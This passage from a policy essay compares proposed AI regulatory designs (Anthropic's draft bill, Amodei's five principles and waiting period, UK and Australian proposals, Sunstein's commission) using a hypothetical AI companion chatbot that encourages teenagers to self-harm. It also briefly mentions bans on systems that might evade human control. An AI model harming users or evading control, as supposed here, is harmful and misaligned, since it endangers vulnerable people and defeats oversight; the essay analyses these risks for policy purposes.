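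The design protects against unjustified blocking better than against capture. A judge could stop the department from blocking a model without good evidence, but if the department chose not to go to court, no other federal agency could halt the model. A developer would need to persuade only that department, whose job includes promoting American business. The design could keep its strict test for an emergency and also let a second body, such as an independent safety board, go to the same judge.

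The framework behind the draft covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. This is nearly the opposite of what Stigler's theory suggests, which is that an established developer would write rules that hurt newcomers. But the draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would spare large developers from following several sets of rules.

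Amodei's essay of 30 November goes much further than the bill. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, including when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally; mandatory tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders; embedded evaluators; a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successor; and safety standards that rise with capability. Authorities could block training or internal use as well as public release if the risk to society was unacceptable.

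The essay does not quantify "unacceptable". According to Diario TI, it would also let a qualified agency, such as CAISI, set the capability thresholds above which a model needs better safeguards. It proposes no values for these thresholds. A technical institute would therefore decide how far AI may advance before safeguards improve, which is one of the most political decisions in the field.

The same agency could extend the waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days. If a developer now produces a much more capable model every 120 days, and needs each model from its first day to work on the next, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days. The developer would go from about three generations a year to fewer than two, and a further 90-day extension would bring that close to one. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models to develop the next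 one and use the new model for safety work. Even so, the agency would have power over the pace of development, and companies would have a great deal to gain from influencing it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own models.

The essay and the draft are also in tension on state law. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as opposing broad federal override of state laws. The draft would override state laws only on some subjects, so the two positions may be compatible. But those subjects include the disclosures and outside checks through which a state could learn about a dangerous model.

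Other politicians would rather have the legislature make the main decision. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". The British human rights committee also wants to prohibit very powerful systems that might evade control. A ban leaves an agency less discretion than a flexible threshold does, but somebody must still decide which models it covers. Legislators would probably ask a technical institute to do this, and its choice of test could determine whether a company may build its next model.

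### A new danger under each design

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Doctors report that a popular AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, has encouraged dozens of teenagers to hurt themselves. A small company runs the app on a frontier model rented from a large developer. Testers could measure how often the chatbot encourages self-harm in simulated conversations with a 14-year-old. The political question is whether to ban the chatbot, restrict it to adults, or accept some danger because it comforts lonely children.

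| Design | Dangers the proposal covers | Who could act on the app | On whose decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | Harms and limits that ministers set | The regulator, with evidence from AISI | Ministers first, unless they have already listed this harm |
| Australian proposal | "Serious risks" from frontier companies' models | The regulator, against the large developer | The regulator's, if the law defines "serious" broadly; otherwise Parliament's |
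| Human rights committee | Risks to human rights in any sector | The single regulator, which could withdraw the app | The regulator's own |
| American institute in statute | Subjects that Congress or the commerce secretary assigns | CAISI could test and report, but not stop the app | The commerce secretary's, if the list of tasks is open |
| Sunstein's commission | AI risks generally, with emergency orders for imminent or catastrophic threats | The commission | Its members', whom the President can probably dismiss |
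| Body modelled on FINRA | Whatever its rules cover | The body, but only against its members | Its board's, with a public agency's approval for a new rule |
| Anthropic's draft | Three listed dangers above the harm thresholds | Nobody could use the bill to halt the model | Congress's, by amending the law |
| Amodei's outline | Mainly biology, cyber-attacks, loss of control and national security | An agency, if it treated this as an unacceptable risk | The agency's, depending on how the law defined its task |

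The human rights committee's regulator could act in the fewest steps because the subject would already be within its remit. Sunstein's commission could also move quickly, since a danger to teenagers now using the app is imminent even if it isn't catastrophic. In both cases unelected officials would make the political choice. The Commons design would take longer if ministers had to add the harm to their list, but voters would know whom to blame. Under Anthropic's thresholds the agency could not act at all, even if the app injured thousands of children, because the harm does not come from a listed source.

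Several designs would not cover the small company that made the companion app. The Australian duties and Amodei's proposed law are aimed at frontier developers, and a body modelled on FINRA could discipline the company only if membership were mandatory. These agencies could press the large developer to change its model or stop renting it out, but that might also affect thousands of harmless apps. If the companion ran on a model that anyone could download, there might be no developer who could still change it.

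Existing regulators would cover some of the gap. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025 and ordered seven companies to provide information. California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month. The Australian online safety regulator's codes restrict what such chatbots may show children. These bodies already must weigh children's safety against other interests, so this example gives only modest support for moving the decision to a new AI agency.

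Regulators that oversee apps mostly lack a way to examine the underlying model before its release. A technical institute could test the model for them without gaining any power over the app. Its statute would need to let other regulators request tests and use the results, and to leave the decision about the app with the regulator that asked.
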